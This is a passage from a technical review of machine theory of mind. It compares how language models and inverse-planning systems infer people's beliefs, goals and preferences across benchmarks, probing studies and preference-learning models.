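| Models compared | ToMBench beliefs | ToMBench desires | ToMATO beliefs | ToMATO desires |
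|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without and with reasoning | 65.6, 83.3 | 61.1, 62.8 | 65.6, 60.5 | 75.9, 68.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, without and with reasoning | 84.6, 87.2 | 68.9, 65.0 | 68.5, 67.9 | 78.2, 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.2, 90.2 | 68.3, 66.1 | 76.6, 72.9 | 82.4, 79.1 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 90.9, 92.3 | 66.1, 68.9 | 80.5, 80.1 | 86.4, 84.8 |

On ToMBench, reasoning raised belief scores in all four pairs, by up to 18 points, but made little difference to desire scores. ToMBench has so few desire questions that changes of two to four points mean little. Every model scored higher on beliefs than on desires in ToMBench and lower in ToMATO, so the order again depends on the test. None of the three tests requires a model to infer a goal from someone's movements, and most of ToMBench's desire questions state the desire, so the results are only indirect evidence about goal questions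 like Karen's.

Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning lowers accuracy. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, much longer than its right ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text, about four characters each) and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

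The long wrong answers may have a simpler explanation. Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters) where they could, so many of these answers may have been cut off before the model reached a conclusion. That would also explain why it helped to stop the reasoning early and demand an answer. A tester who sees scores fall as reasoning gets longer should first count how many responses are unfinished.

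The answer options can also cause errors. HiToM questions have up to 15 options. When Gong and colleagues removed them and let the models name the place themselves, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning did slightly worse. In the reasoning the researchers read, models often tried to justify each option in turn, much as GPT-4o did with the crisps and the remote control.

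A test can also separate planning from inferring someone's mental state. *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025) did this with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model did better than people when it was given someone's preferences and only had to plan around them, but people did better by 11% when the preferences had to be found out first. The paper suggests that people know they should ask what someone wants. If that is right, the model's weakness was in seeking evidence, which a test with a fixed story can't detect.

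### What a correct answer shows

Right answers need explaining as much as wrong ones. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish two claims that researchers often confuse. The first is that a model gives the same answers as people about what someone thinks or wants. The second is that it infers those answers from the person's actions by the same kind of computation as people do. They argue that this confusion causes much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind. Most of the favourable evidence is about whether the answers match, while most of the unfavourable evidence is about how the model reached them.

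They compare this with multiplication. A program could store a table of products and add a new entry each time it got one wrong. It would make fewer mistakes over time without learning to multiply. Psychologists use the mirror test to find out whether animals and infants recognise themselves. An engineer could similarly program a robot to pass the test by touching its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot had recognised itself.

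Always choosing the unseen object in MMToM-QA is such a rule. Hu and colleagues recommend testing a principle in situations that look different. For example, a system might learn from scenes in which someone crosses a pit by a bridge instead of going around it, and then have to interpret someone who goes through a hole in a wall.

Such a test shows whether a method is general, but not whether people use the same method. A pocket calculator can multiply numbers it has never been given before, but it doesn't do it the way a schoolchild would. Likewise, a program that did exact inverse planning would pass in every new kitchen, even if people infer goals differently. Psychologists haven't agreed on how people do it. Besides inverse planning, Hu and colleagues mention the proposals that people imagine themselves in the other person's place, or that they read mental states directly from visible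 features of the movement. Generality is enough for someone who only needs a model to infer goals correctly, but shared computation matters to someone who wants to use the model to study people or expects it to make human mistakes.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. In one variation on a false-belief test, a transparent bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. Several models still answered that a person looking at the bag would expect chocolate. People also do worse on this version, though not as badly as models, and a model might fail because it doesn't apply the information it has about transparency. Remembering the contents of 16 containers is a similar extra demand. This partly supports Yi and colleagues, since a record that handles such demands makes the test purer, as long as it doesn't also handle what the test is meant to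 measure.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can study how a model reaches an answer by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a character holds a certain belief.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the model Mistral-7B stories from BigToM, such as the one in which a colleague swaps the barista Noor's oat milk for almond milk. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then trained probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not detect whether Noor believed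 it, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* found similar traces of belief in a model that processes video.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Zhu and colleagues therefore altered the activations along the direction the probes had found. Mistral's score on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a random change had no effect. Its score on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the effect was a general shift towards answers that differ from the facts.

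In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. They found that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story and keeps these marks together. To answer, it uses the marks for the character and the container to find the right drink, and only then retrieves the word for it.

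They tested this by copying activations from one story into another. Copying from a late layer made the model answer with the other story's drink, "tea" instead of "coffee". Copying from an earlier layer made it answer "beer", the other drink in the original story. This is what we would expect if the model was still carrying a mark for "the first drink" at that layer and had not yet retrieved the word "tea". When the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model adds another mark, which it uses to update what the observer believes.

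In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), models read that Anna believes a cup is blue but that the cup is really red. The models store the believed and real colours in the same way, and altering the stored colour changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. A separate part of the activations, at the point where the question comes, determines whether they report the believed or the real colour. Steele and colleagues limit their claim to how models keep track of who believes what, and did not test whether models use these beliefs to predict or explain actions.

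All this is good evidence that models have a working mechanism for tracking beliefs in short stories, including beliefs that depend on what someone saw. It also makes the errors on MMToM-QA more puzzling, because a model that can update a belief from a sentence about who saw whom should be able to register that Mary has seen the crisps. The mechanism may fail in longer stories, or the model may keep the information but not use it when the question is about a goal.

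### Looking for desires

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gave a reason to expect models to represent desires as well as beliefs. People write what they do because of their beliefs, desires and intentions, so inferring all three can help a model predict text. But far fewer researchers have looked for desires inside models than for beliefs, and the results for desires are weaker.

The closest comparable work is *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), which uses the campers' conversations from NegotiationToM. One copy of a model reads the conversation. The researchers insert its activations from a single layer into a second copy, which has to answer questions about each camper from those activations. An earlier paper, *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025), used a similar pair of models.

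The second copy recovered desires correctly at most 41% of the time, compared with 28% for beliefs and 21% for intentions. It did best with activations from the first few layers, and by layer 24 its score for desires had fallen to 13% or less. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers.

The second copy could also produce this pattern by in effect reading the conversation and working out the desires itself, since it is a complete language model and activations in the earliest layers are still close to the words. Its scores with early layers were close to those the model got by answering directly, as we would expect if it did this. A linear probe is too simple to work out desires or beliefs from the words, so the belief studies, which used linear probes, are better evidence that the information was already in the activations.

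Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a linear probe to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. This differs from inferring a desire, because nobody in the text is acting on one. The probe was right for about 61% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The first version of the paper had reported 84.5%, so early results of this kind need checking. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead look for the preferences and goals of the model itself, or of a character it is playing.

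As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that a model internally represents a goal it had to infer from a person's actions. The belief experiments could be adapted to look for one. A researcher could write pairs of stories that mention the same objects and differ only in what a woman does. For example, she might walk past an apple to a cabinet in one story and stop at the apple in the other. Neither story would say what she wants, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a word that names her goal. The researcher would then copy the activations that seem to carry the goal from one story into the other, and ask the model what she wants and where she will go next. If both answers changed together, the model would be using the goal to explain and predict her actions.

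## How to improve goal inference with explicit planning models

A language model can follow every event in a scene and still draw the wrong conclusion about what someone wants. GPT-4o did this when it had a correct record of Karen leaving the crisps in the microwave. With inverse planning, the model only has to predict what someone with a certain goal and belief would do. A program uses the model to estimate how likely Karen would be to close the door on the crisps if she wanted them, and how likely if she wanted the remote control. It then applies Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each goal is.

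Shi and colleagues argue that language models are much better at predicting what someone with a given goal will do than at inferring the goal from what they do. A model can easily write a lie for someone who wants to hinder a friend, but it often fails to recognise the same lie when reading it.

### Estimating how likely each action is

Jin and colleagues built BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models) alongside MMToM-QA. It answers a question in four steps:

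1. GPT-4 turns the written description into formal statements, such as In(apple, fridge), and a list of actions. A vision program does the same for the video, and the system merges the two.
2. GPT-4 turns the two answer options into two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief.
3. For each hypothesis, the system works out where the person could still think the object is at each step, given what she has seen. It gives this list, the goal and the state of the flat to a small language model. Language models assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the system can read off the probability of the action she actually took.
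4. It multiplies these probabilities together, allows for how plausible the stated belief is, and picks the hypothesis with the higher result.

The small model is GPT-J or LLaMA 2, both many times smaller than GPT-4. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 1,000 simulated searches with recorded goals and beliefs. The training data included no example questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with video and text. The last column covers questions like the one about Mary, who has just closed a cabinet with crisps in it.

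| Set-up | Beliefs | Goals | Questions like Mary's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | 55.3 | 34.7 | 4.0 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, not fine-tuned | 79.7 | 51.0 | 16.0 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 69.0 | 56.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, not fine-tuned | 66.0 | 53.3 | 29.3 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 80.3 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 83.3 |

Without fine-tuning, the calculation already gives good belief scores, but goal scores stay near the chance level of 50% because Bayes' rule can't correct a bad likelihood. To get Mary's question right, the small model has to assign a low probability to people shutting the cabinet when they want the crisps inside. It seems to have learned this from the 1,000 searches.

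Those searches came from the same kind of program as the test videos, so some of the improvement may come from learning how that program moves people around. Jin and colleagues report that BIP-ALM also works on searches that real people steered in new flats, though those people had been assigned objects to fetch too.

The training data didn't help much without the calculation. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Video-LLaMA 2, on the same searches and had it answer directly, and its overall score was no better than chance.

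BIP-ALM doesn't represent which way a person is facing, and Jin and colleagues expected this to hurt it on questions like the one about William, who walks towards the side of the kitchen with the dishwasher. Yet with LLaMA 2 it got 80.0% of these questions right, its best result on any type of goal question. This is further evidence that most of these questions don't require reasoning about the person's path.

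### Adding a second person

Shi and colleagues extended the method to two people in LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning). Each hypothesis has three parts: where one person thinks things are, whether she is trying to help or hinder the other, and what she thinks the other wants. GPT-4o estimates how likely each of her actions and remarks would be under each hypothesis. Suppose she has just put a potato in the fridge and is trying to hinder the other person. GPT-4o rates it likely that she will walk to the table, but unlikely that she will say she found a potato in the fridge. If she does say so, it becomes less probable that she is trying to hinder.

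LIMP describes everything in ordinary language, so it needs no fine-tuning. It also uses the text to fill gaps in the vision model's output. If that output is only that someone "grabs some object", GPT-4o may infer from the conversation that the object was juice. Filling these gaps raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%.

On MuMA-ToM, LIMP scored 93.4% on beliefs, 67.7% on social goals and 68.7% on beliefs about another's goal. It averaged 76.6%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o alone and 93.5% for people. BIP-ALM, which cannot represent helping or hindering, scored 33.9%, about chance.

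Most of LIMP's advantage seems to come from inverse planning. Without it, LIMP's score fell to 55.3%, and GPT-4o scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the true list of actions. These results are hard to reconcile with Yi and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o scored 79.6% on the same benchmark after translating the story into formal actions, with no inverse planning. The two studies presented the scenes differently, and GPT-4o's scores on this benchmark depend heavily on how the scenes are presented.

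LIMP has no way to guard against actions that the vision model invents. For example, when a woman opens and closes a fridge, the vision model may report that she also took something out. LIMP then treats the invented action as evidence of what she wants, and it can't use the text to correct the error.

### Choosing what to include

BIP-ALM and LIMP always use the variables that their designers chose. AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, chooses them separately for each question, along with how far back in the story to look. GPT-4o supplies the estimates, and the system works in a loop:

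1. GPT-4o lists what happened at each time step and identifies the mental state that the question is about.
2. Starting with the last time step alone, it proposes the fewest hidden variables that could answer the question. These can include the person's observation, belief and goal.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, drops the implausible ones and estimates the probabilities that connect the rest. The system combines these into a probability for each answer.
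4. The system scores the result. If the score is high enough, it gives the most probable answer.
5. If not, the system tries adding each missing variable and keeps the one that raises the score most. When no addition raises it and the score is still too low, the system goes back one more time step and repeats the process from step 2.

The score is:

U = −H − 0.02 × n

Here n is the number of hidden variables, and H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. H is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. A new variable is worth adding only if it reduces H by more than 0.02.

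Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a florist named Kavya, who sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them, and she starts making a bouquet with them. The task is to infer whether she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM begins with her observation and her belief. These don't show whether she noticed the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.5 and the score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. AutoToM then adds her goal, a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal is unlikely to use roses she thinks are ruined, so the probability that Kavya thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97, and the score rises to −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195.

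AutoToM stops once the score reaches −0.693, which is a low threshold for a question with two options. With three hidden variables, it accepts an answer with a probability of only about 0.67. With three options, as in MuMA-ToM, the same threshold requires a probability of about 0.8 if the other two answers are equally likely. The score also rises with certainty whether or not the answer is right, so a variable with badly estimated likelihoods can push the score past the threshold by giving a wrong answer high probability.

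On MMToM-QA, AutoToM scored 88.7% on beliefs and 62.3% on goals, compared with 55.7% and 32.3% for GPT-4o alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the loop switched off. The next table gives each version's overall score and its average number of language model calls per MMToM-QA question.

| Version | MMToM-QA (%) | All five benchmarks (%) | Calls per MMToM-QA question |
|---|---|---|---|
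| Full AutoToM | 75.5 | 80.9 | 31 |
| Last time step only | 74.3 | 68.7 | 13 |
| All time steps | 76.5 | 78.0 | 117 |
| Never adds variables | 76.2 | 76.9 | 35 |
| Always uses the standard belief-and-goal model | 79.8 | 72.0 | 41 |

On MMToM-QA, a fixed model with beliefs and goals scores four points higher than full AutoToM, which chooses its variables automatically, because every question there is about one person's beliefs and goals. But on MuMA-ToM, the same fixed model scores 50.8%, compared with 81.4% for full AutoToM. A tester with only one kind of scene is probably better off choosing the variables by hand.

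### Proposing what someone might want

MMToM-QA lists the possible goals in its answer options, but outside a test, an observer has to think of them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system called LAIP, in which a language model first proposes a list of preferences someone might have. At each step, the model predicts how likely each available action would be under each preference. When the person acts, an ordinary program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference.

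Their first study is a version of the food-truck experiment with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. A man walks past the Chinese restaurant until he can see whether the Japanese one is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The Mexican restaurant is open the whole time. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, he probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, his walk makes little sense and suggests weak or inconsistent preferences.

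GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5%. LAIP raised the probability of the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican to 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and lowered it to 0.3% when it was open. When Gelpí and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave 1.2% and 1.9%. It hardly distinguished the two cases, and when the restaurant was closed, it rated the correct ranking as less likely than before the man moved. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods that have a model reason in rounds, became more confident that he preferred Chinese food, apparently because he ended up eating it.

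The second study compared the conclusions that seven language models drew from ten routes with those of an optimal Bayesian observer, a program with no language model in it. The observer assumes that each restaurant is open with probability 0.95 and that people nearly always take the shortest route to their favourite. The table shows how closely the answers of five of the models correlate with the observer's.

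| Language model | Full LAIP | LAIP, but the model applies Bayes' rule | All LAIP steps in one prompt | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

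GPT-4o could do the arithmetic as well as the program, but GPT-3.5 couldn't do it at all. GPT-3.5's likelihoods gave a correlation of 0.62 when the program combined them, but no correlation when GPT-3.5 combined them itself. Gelpí and colleagues didn't ask people about these routes. They expect people to agree with the optimal observer because people agreed with a similar model in Baker and colleagues' food-truck work.

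On the goal questions in MMToM-QA, LAIP scored 67.5% using GPT-4 and text alone. It correctly answered 80.4% of the questions like Mary's, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4 by itself and 65.0% for people reading the text. But on questions like the one about Mark, which include his belief about the cabinet, it scored 46.6%, no better than guessing. LAIP's hypotheses are mainly about preferences, so it may not properly use a belief given in the question.

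LAIP can also discount choices that someone had little say in. In another test, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice and remembers four of Alice's lunches. Alice chose Thai food once. On other days she was stuck in a tiny town with only fast food and coffee shops, or was ill and needed something plain. LAIP put 37% of the probability on Thai or Indian food, both of which Alice actually liked. The direct answer put less than 5% on those two cuisines and 62% on comfort food, cheap food and home cooking.

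LAIP needs many model calls because it evaluates each hypothesis separately at every step. With 20 hypotheses, a search of 36 actions would take at least 720 calls. The list of hypotheses can also omit the person's actual preference or include stereotypes about them, and the update can't add a preference that is missing from the list.

### Writing a new model for each scene

LAIP still relies on a language model to estimate what people would do. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write a program that calculates this. The system, LIRAS, uses the description of a scene to write its rules in PDDL, the formal language that PDDL-MIND also uses. It then writes a model of a rational agent, with the goals, beliefs, rewards or costs that the scene requires, and reads the pictures one grid square at a time. A conventional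 planning program calculates how good each action would be for each possible agent, and infers the mental states from the path.

Ying and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model, and compared the answers with people's judgments in the food truck and astronaut experiments described earlier. The table gives the correlations.

| System | Food trucks: beliefs | Food trucks: desires | Astronauts: rewards | Astronauts: costs |
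|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| LIRAS without the planning program | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

In the second row, Gemini wrote the same formal model but then answered the questions itself. It did no better than with only the pictures and instructions, so writing down the rules helps little unless something carries out the calculation.

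Baker and colleagues' hand-built food-truck model scored 0.78 on beliefs and 0.91 on desires. LIRAS matches it on beliefs but scores lower on desires. Part of that difference may come from the five scenes with senseless routes, which Baker and colleagues left out and Ying and colleagues kept.

LIRAS is most useful when the rules change. In one set of scenes, a player collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. When each key worked only once, people who saw the start of one route thought the player wanted gem B, because the player could have used closer keys to reach the others. When they learned that keys could be reused, they rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way. OpenAI's o3 did the opposite, rating A and B about equally likely under the first rule and favouring B under the second. Across all the scenes with reusable keys, LIRAS's judgments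 correlated with people's at 0.75 and o3's at 0.52. In the other four versions of the game, the two systems' correlations were close, and o3's was slightly higher in two.

The method needs simple, clearly defined scenes. Ying and colleagues had to specify the possible actions and the size of the grid. The system rewrites its program until it runs, but the program's rules may still be wrong. LIRAS can't yet handle continuous spaces or people who compete with each other. Video of a furnished flat would be much harder to interpret than a grid.

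### Learning from movement paths

A system can also learn the link between mental states and actions from examples, without a language model. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called BDIBottleneck on 2,040 simulated walks around a map with 24 places to visit. Each simulated person has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed.

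One part of the network estimates desires from ten of the person's past walks. Another estimates beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has shut. A third predicts the destination from only the estimated desires and beliefs and the current path so far. During training, Doering and colleagues gave the network the true desires, beliefs and destinations.

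Given half of a walk, the network named the right place 36% of the time, both for people it had trained on and for new ones, compared with 4% for guessing. It also did better than most of the comparison networks, but its main attraction is that a researcher can change an estimated desire or belief and see what happens to the prediction.

Changing the desires worked well. When Doering and colleagues replaced a person's estimated desires with those typical of someone who wants a particular thing, such as food, the probability that the person would go to a matching place rose by 15 percentage points on average. It rose by 34 points when they used an artificial desire for that thing alone.

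Changing the beliefs had much less effect. Marking a person's destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar people and 2.4 points for new ones. In the simulator, nobody walks to a place they think is closed, so the probability should have dropped to zero. The smaller effect is only borderline significant when the analysis treats each person, rather than each walk, as one observation.

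Doering and colleagues then made the same changes in the simulator and let the simulated person choose again. The network's first choice matched the new destination in at most 22% of cases after a change of desire and 9% after a change of belief.

Removing the belief part altogether changed the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire part made it substantially worse. Doering and colleagues take the first result to mean that the belief part costs nothing in accuracy. It also means that the network hardly needs beliefs to predict where people go. It wasn't very good at finding them, either. It was right about 76% of the entries in people's beliefs, but since people think at most 5 of the 24 places are closed, always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time. (The network did find some of the false beliefs, which that rule never would.)

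This is the reverse of MMToM-QA, where language models infer beliefs better than goals. The likely reason is that the simulator contains few false beliefs to learn from. The network detected false beliefs better when Doering and colleagues made them more common.

### Why scores for the same system differ

AutoToM's score on MMToM-QA appears as 75.5% in some places and 83.0% in others. The 75.5% is for the automatic version with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues report 79.8% when they choose the variables by hand, and no version in their paper reaches 83.0%. A revised system or a newer language model could explain the higher figure, but the cause is not established, so 75.5% is safer for comparisons.

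Other differences are easier to trace to the input. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scores 76.7% overall with video and text but 70.5% with text alone. Gelpí and colleagues compare LAIP's 67.5% on goals with the 61.7% that BIP-ALM gets from text using GPT-J. The comparison is fair because LAIP had no video, but it omits the 73.3% that BIP-ALM reaches with video.

Similar overall scores can also hide opposite changes in belief and goal inference. SimToM, the prompting method that filters a story to one person's perspective, scored 52.5% overall in Jin and colleagues' test, which used GPT-4 and text, and 51.0% in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used GPT-4o and merged information from video and text. Its belief score rose from 64.3% in the first test to 75.7% in the second, while its goal score fell from 40.7% to 26.3%.

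The goal scores on MMToM-QA are therefore best compared within each kind of input.

| System | Language model | Input | Beliefs (%) | Goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | LLaMA 2, fine-tuned | Video and text | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | Video and text | 88.7 | 62.3 |
| LAIP | GPT-4 | Text | – | 67.5 |
| BIP-ALM | GPT-J, fine-tuned | Text | 81.7 | 61.7 |

With video, BIP-ALM is clearly better than AutoToM at inferring goals, even though its language model is far weaker. Training on the right kind of searches evidently matters more here than general ability. With text alone, LAIP's six-point lead could be due to chance.

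GPT-4o scored 85.7% on goals with PDDL-MIND's record of events, which involves no inverse planning, and none of these systems matches that. The newer GPT-5.4 averaged 85.4% on MuMA-ToM without help, more than LIMP (76.6%) or AutoToM (81.4%) scored with GPT-4o. But it scored 49.7% on MMToM-QA's goal questions, well below BIP-ALM's score with a small model from 2023.

### What each method needs and how it fails

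| Method | Needed in advance | Cost | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | A formal vocabulary for the scene and 1,000 searches with known goals and beliefs | Fine-tuning once, then a small model | Poor likelihoods, or details missing from the video |
| LIMP | Three mental variables chosen by hand | Estimates for every action and remark, with prompts that grow as the scene goes on | The vision model invents actions |
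| AutoToM | A list of the kinds of variable it may use | About 31 calls per MMToM-QA question | Irrelevant hypotheses, or a necessary variable left out |
| LAIP | A description of the setting | One call or more per hypothesis per step | The true preference isn't on the list |
| LIRAS | Written rules, possible actions and a grid | Rewriting the program until it runs, then planning on an ordinary computer | Misread pictures or wrong rules |
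| BDIBottleneck | True desires, beliefs and destinations for about 2,000 walks, and a fixed list of places | Training once, with no language model | Weak beliefs, and no such labels for real people |

BIP-ALM is the best of these methods for household searches like those in MMToM-QA if a tester has suitable training data. AutoToM is the easier choice without it. LIRAS suits small worlds with unusual rules.

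Whichever method a tester chooses, the intermediate numbers are worth reading. If BIP-ALM gets Mary's question wrong, the tester can look up the probability it assigned to her closing the cabinet if she wanted the crisps. A tester can't do this when a model only answers "the crisps". The same check can reveal likelihoods that are too extreme. Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate how rationally people choose, and a system that multiplies such estimates over 36 actions will assign far too high a probability to one goal.

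## Whether inferring goals amounts to modelling preferences

A system might identify the right goal in every household search and still fail to identify what anyone prefers, since a woman looking for crisps may be fetching them for a guest. This difference matters because many researchers want AI systems to infer goals in order to learn people's preferences and act on them.

### The argument that desires matter more

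De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, holds that AI systems must be able to learn what people value if they are to be safe and ethical. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make a more practical case. People will let a system plan their travel or choose their news only if it reliably acts on their preferences. Preferences are hard to write down, so the system has to learn them. Neither paper compares desires with beliefs, but a few more premises turn their point into a comparison:

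1. A system that serves someone has to choose actions whose outcomes she would favour.
2. To choose them, it needs a ranking of outcomes from her point of view.
3. Her desires and preferences supply that ranking. Her beliefs don't, because they only describe how she takes the world to be.
4. The system can often check the facts for itself, for instance by looking in the cabinet, but no inspection of the cabinet will reveal what she wants.
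5. So a system that knows her beliefs but not her desires has nothing to aim at, while one that knows her desires and the facts can often help.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is true of a robot that fetches wine, but many kinds of help depend on what the person believes. For example, according to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, driverless cars will probably need to infer the mental states of drivers and pedestrians to predict what they will do. A pedestrian at the kerb obviously wants to cross, but the car needs to know whether she has seen it.

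Deferring to people can also require knowing their beliefs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two rules that a system might follow. The system could defer to a person's beliefs when she is more likely to be right than it is, or defer whenever she will believe that it should have done so. The rules lead to different actions when she is wrong but wants to stay in charge, but both require the system to infer what she believes. The argument therefore shows that a helpful system must infer people's desires, but it doesn't show that the system can ignore their beliefs.

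### Wants that never show in behaviour

De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. Most of us would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but few of us have run away from one. A system that learned only from behaviour would have no direct evidence of this preference, or of what people want from technology that doesn't exist yet. Statistics about other people can sometimes make up for the missing evidence, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like a new band, but they are less reliable for very personal situations and useless for unprecedented ones.

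De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some values from others. Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu and thinks the vaccine will help. If she doesn't value the vaccine for its own sake, its value to her is the difference she expects it to make:

V(vaccine) = [V(flu) × P(flu | vaccine) + V(no flu) × P(no flu | vaccine)] − [V(flu) × P(flu | no vaccine) + V(no flu) × P(no flu | no vaccine)]

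Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her. If she thinks it makes no difference to her risk, it is worth 0. The formula uses her own probabilities, so an observer needs to know her beliefs to work out even this simple preference.

The method explains how we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, since nearly everyone values their health and scorpions threaten it. But the observer must already know some basic values to start from. The method also assumes that people want whatever they think will get them what they value, which is often false.

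### When a choice misleads the observer

Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A common model of this inconsistency, hyperbolic discounting, divides the value of an outcome by 1 + k × d, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. Evans and colleagues built this model into a program that infers preferences from where simulated people go to eat.

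One of these people, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values the café at 20 and the doughnuts at 11, that k is 1, and that each step adds one unit of delay.

| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut shop to her now | Value of the café to her now |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 ÷ (1 + 3) = 2.75 | 20 ÷ (1 + 5) = 3.33 |
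| One step from the doughnut shop | 11 ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5 | 20 ÷ (1 + 3) = 5 |

At the start she prefers the café, so she heads for it. Near the doughnut shop her preference reverses and she goes in. An observer who assumes that people are consistent will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, although she values the café almost twice as much. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a six-step route that avoids the shop. By that route, the café is worth 20 ÷ 7 = 2.86 to her at the start, still slightly more than the doughnuts.

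In another example, someone eats at a doughnut chain twice and at the café once, taking a detour like Beth's to get there. An observer who only counts choices will say he prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% also said he prefers the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that isn't a clear majority, but if people had only counted his choices, almost all of them would have said doughnuts.

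A walker's ignorance can also mislead an observer. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's long route is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café, an explanation some participants gave. If the observer assumes that the walker knew about the closure, the route gives no evidence about whether the walker likes noodles.

The program can sort out tastes, false beliefs and impatience because Evans and colleagues told it which kinds of mistake to consider.

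### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a system cannot discover people's mistakes for itself just by observing enough of their behaviour.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action to her in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation:

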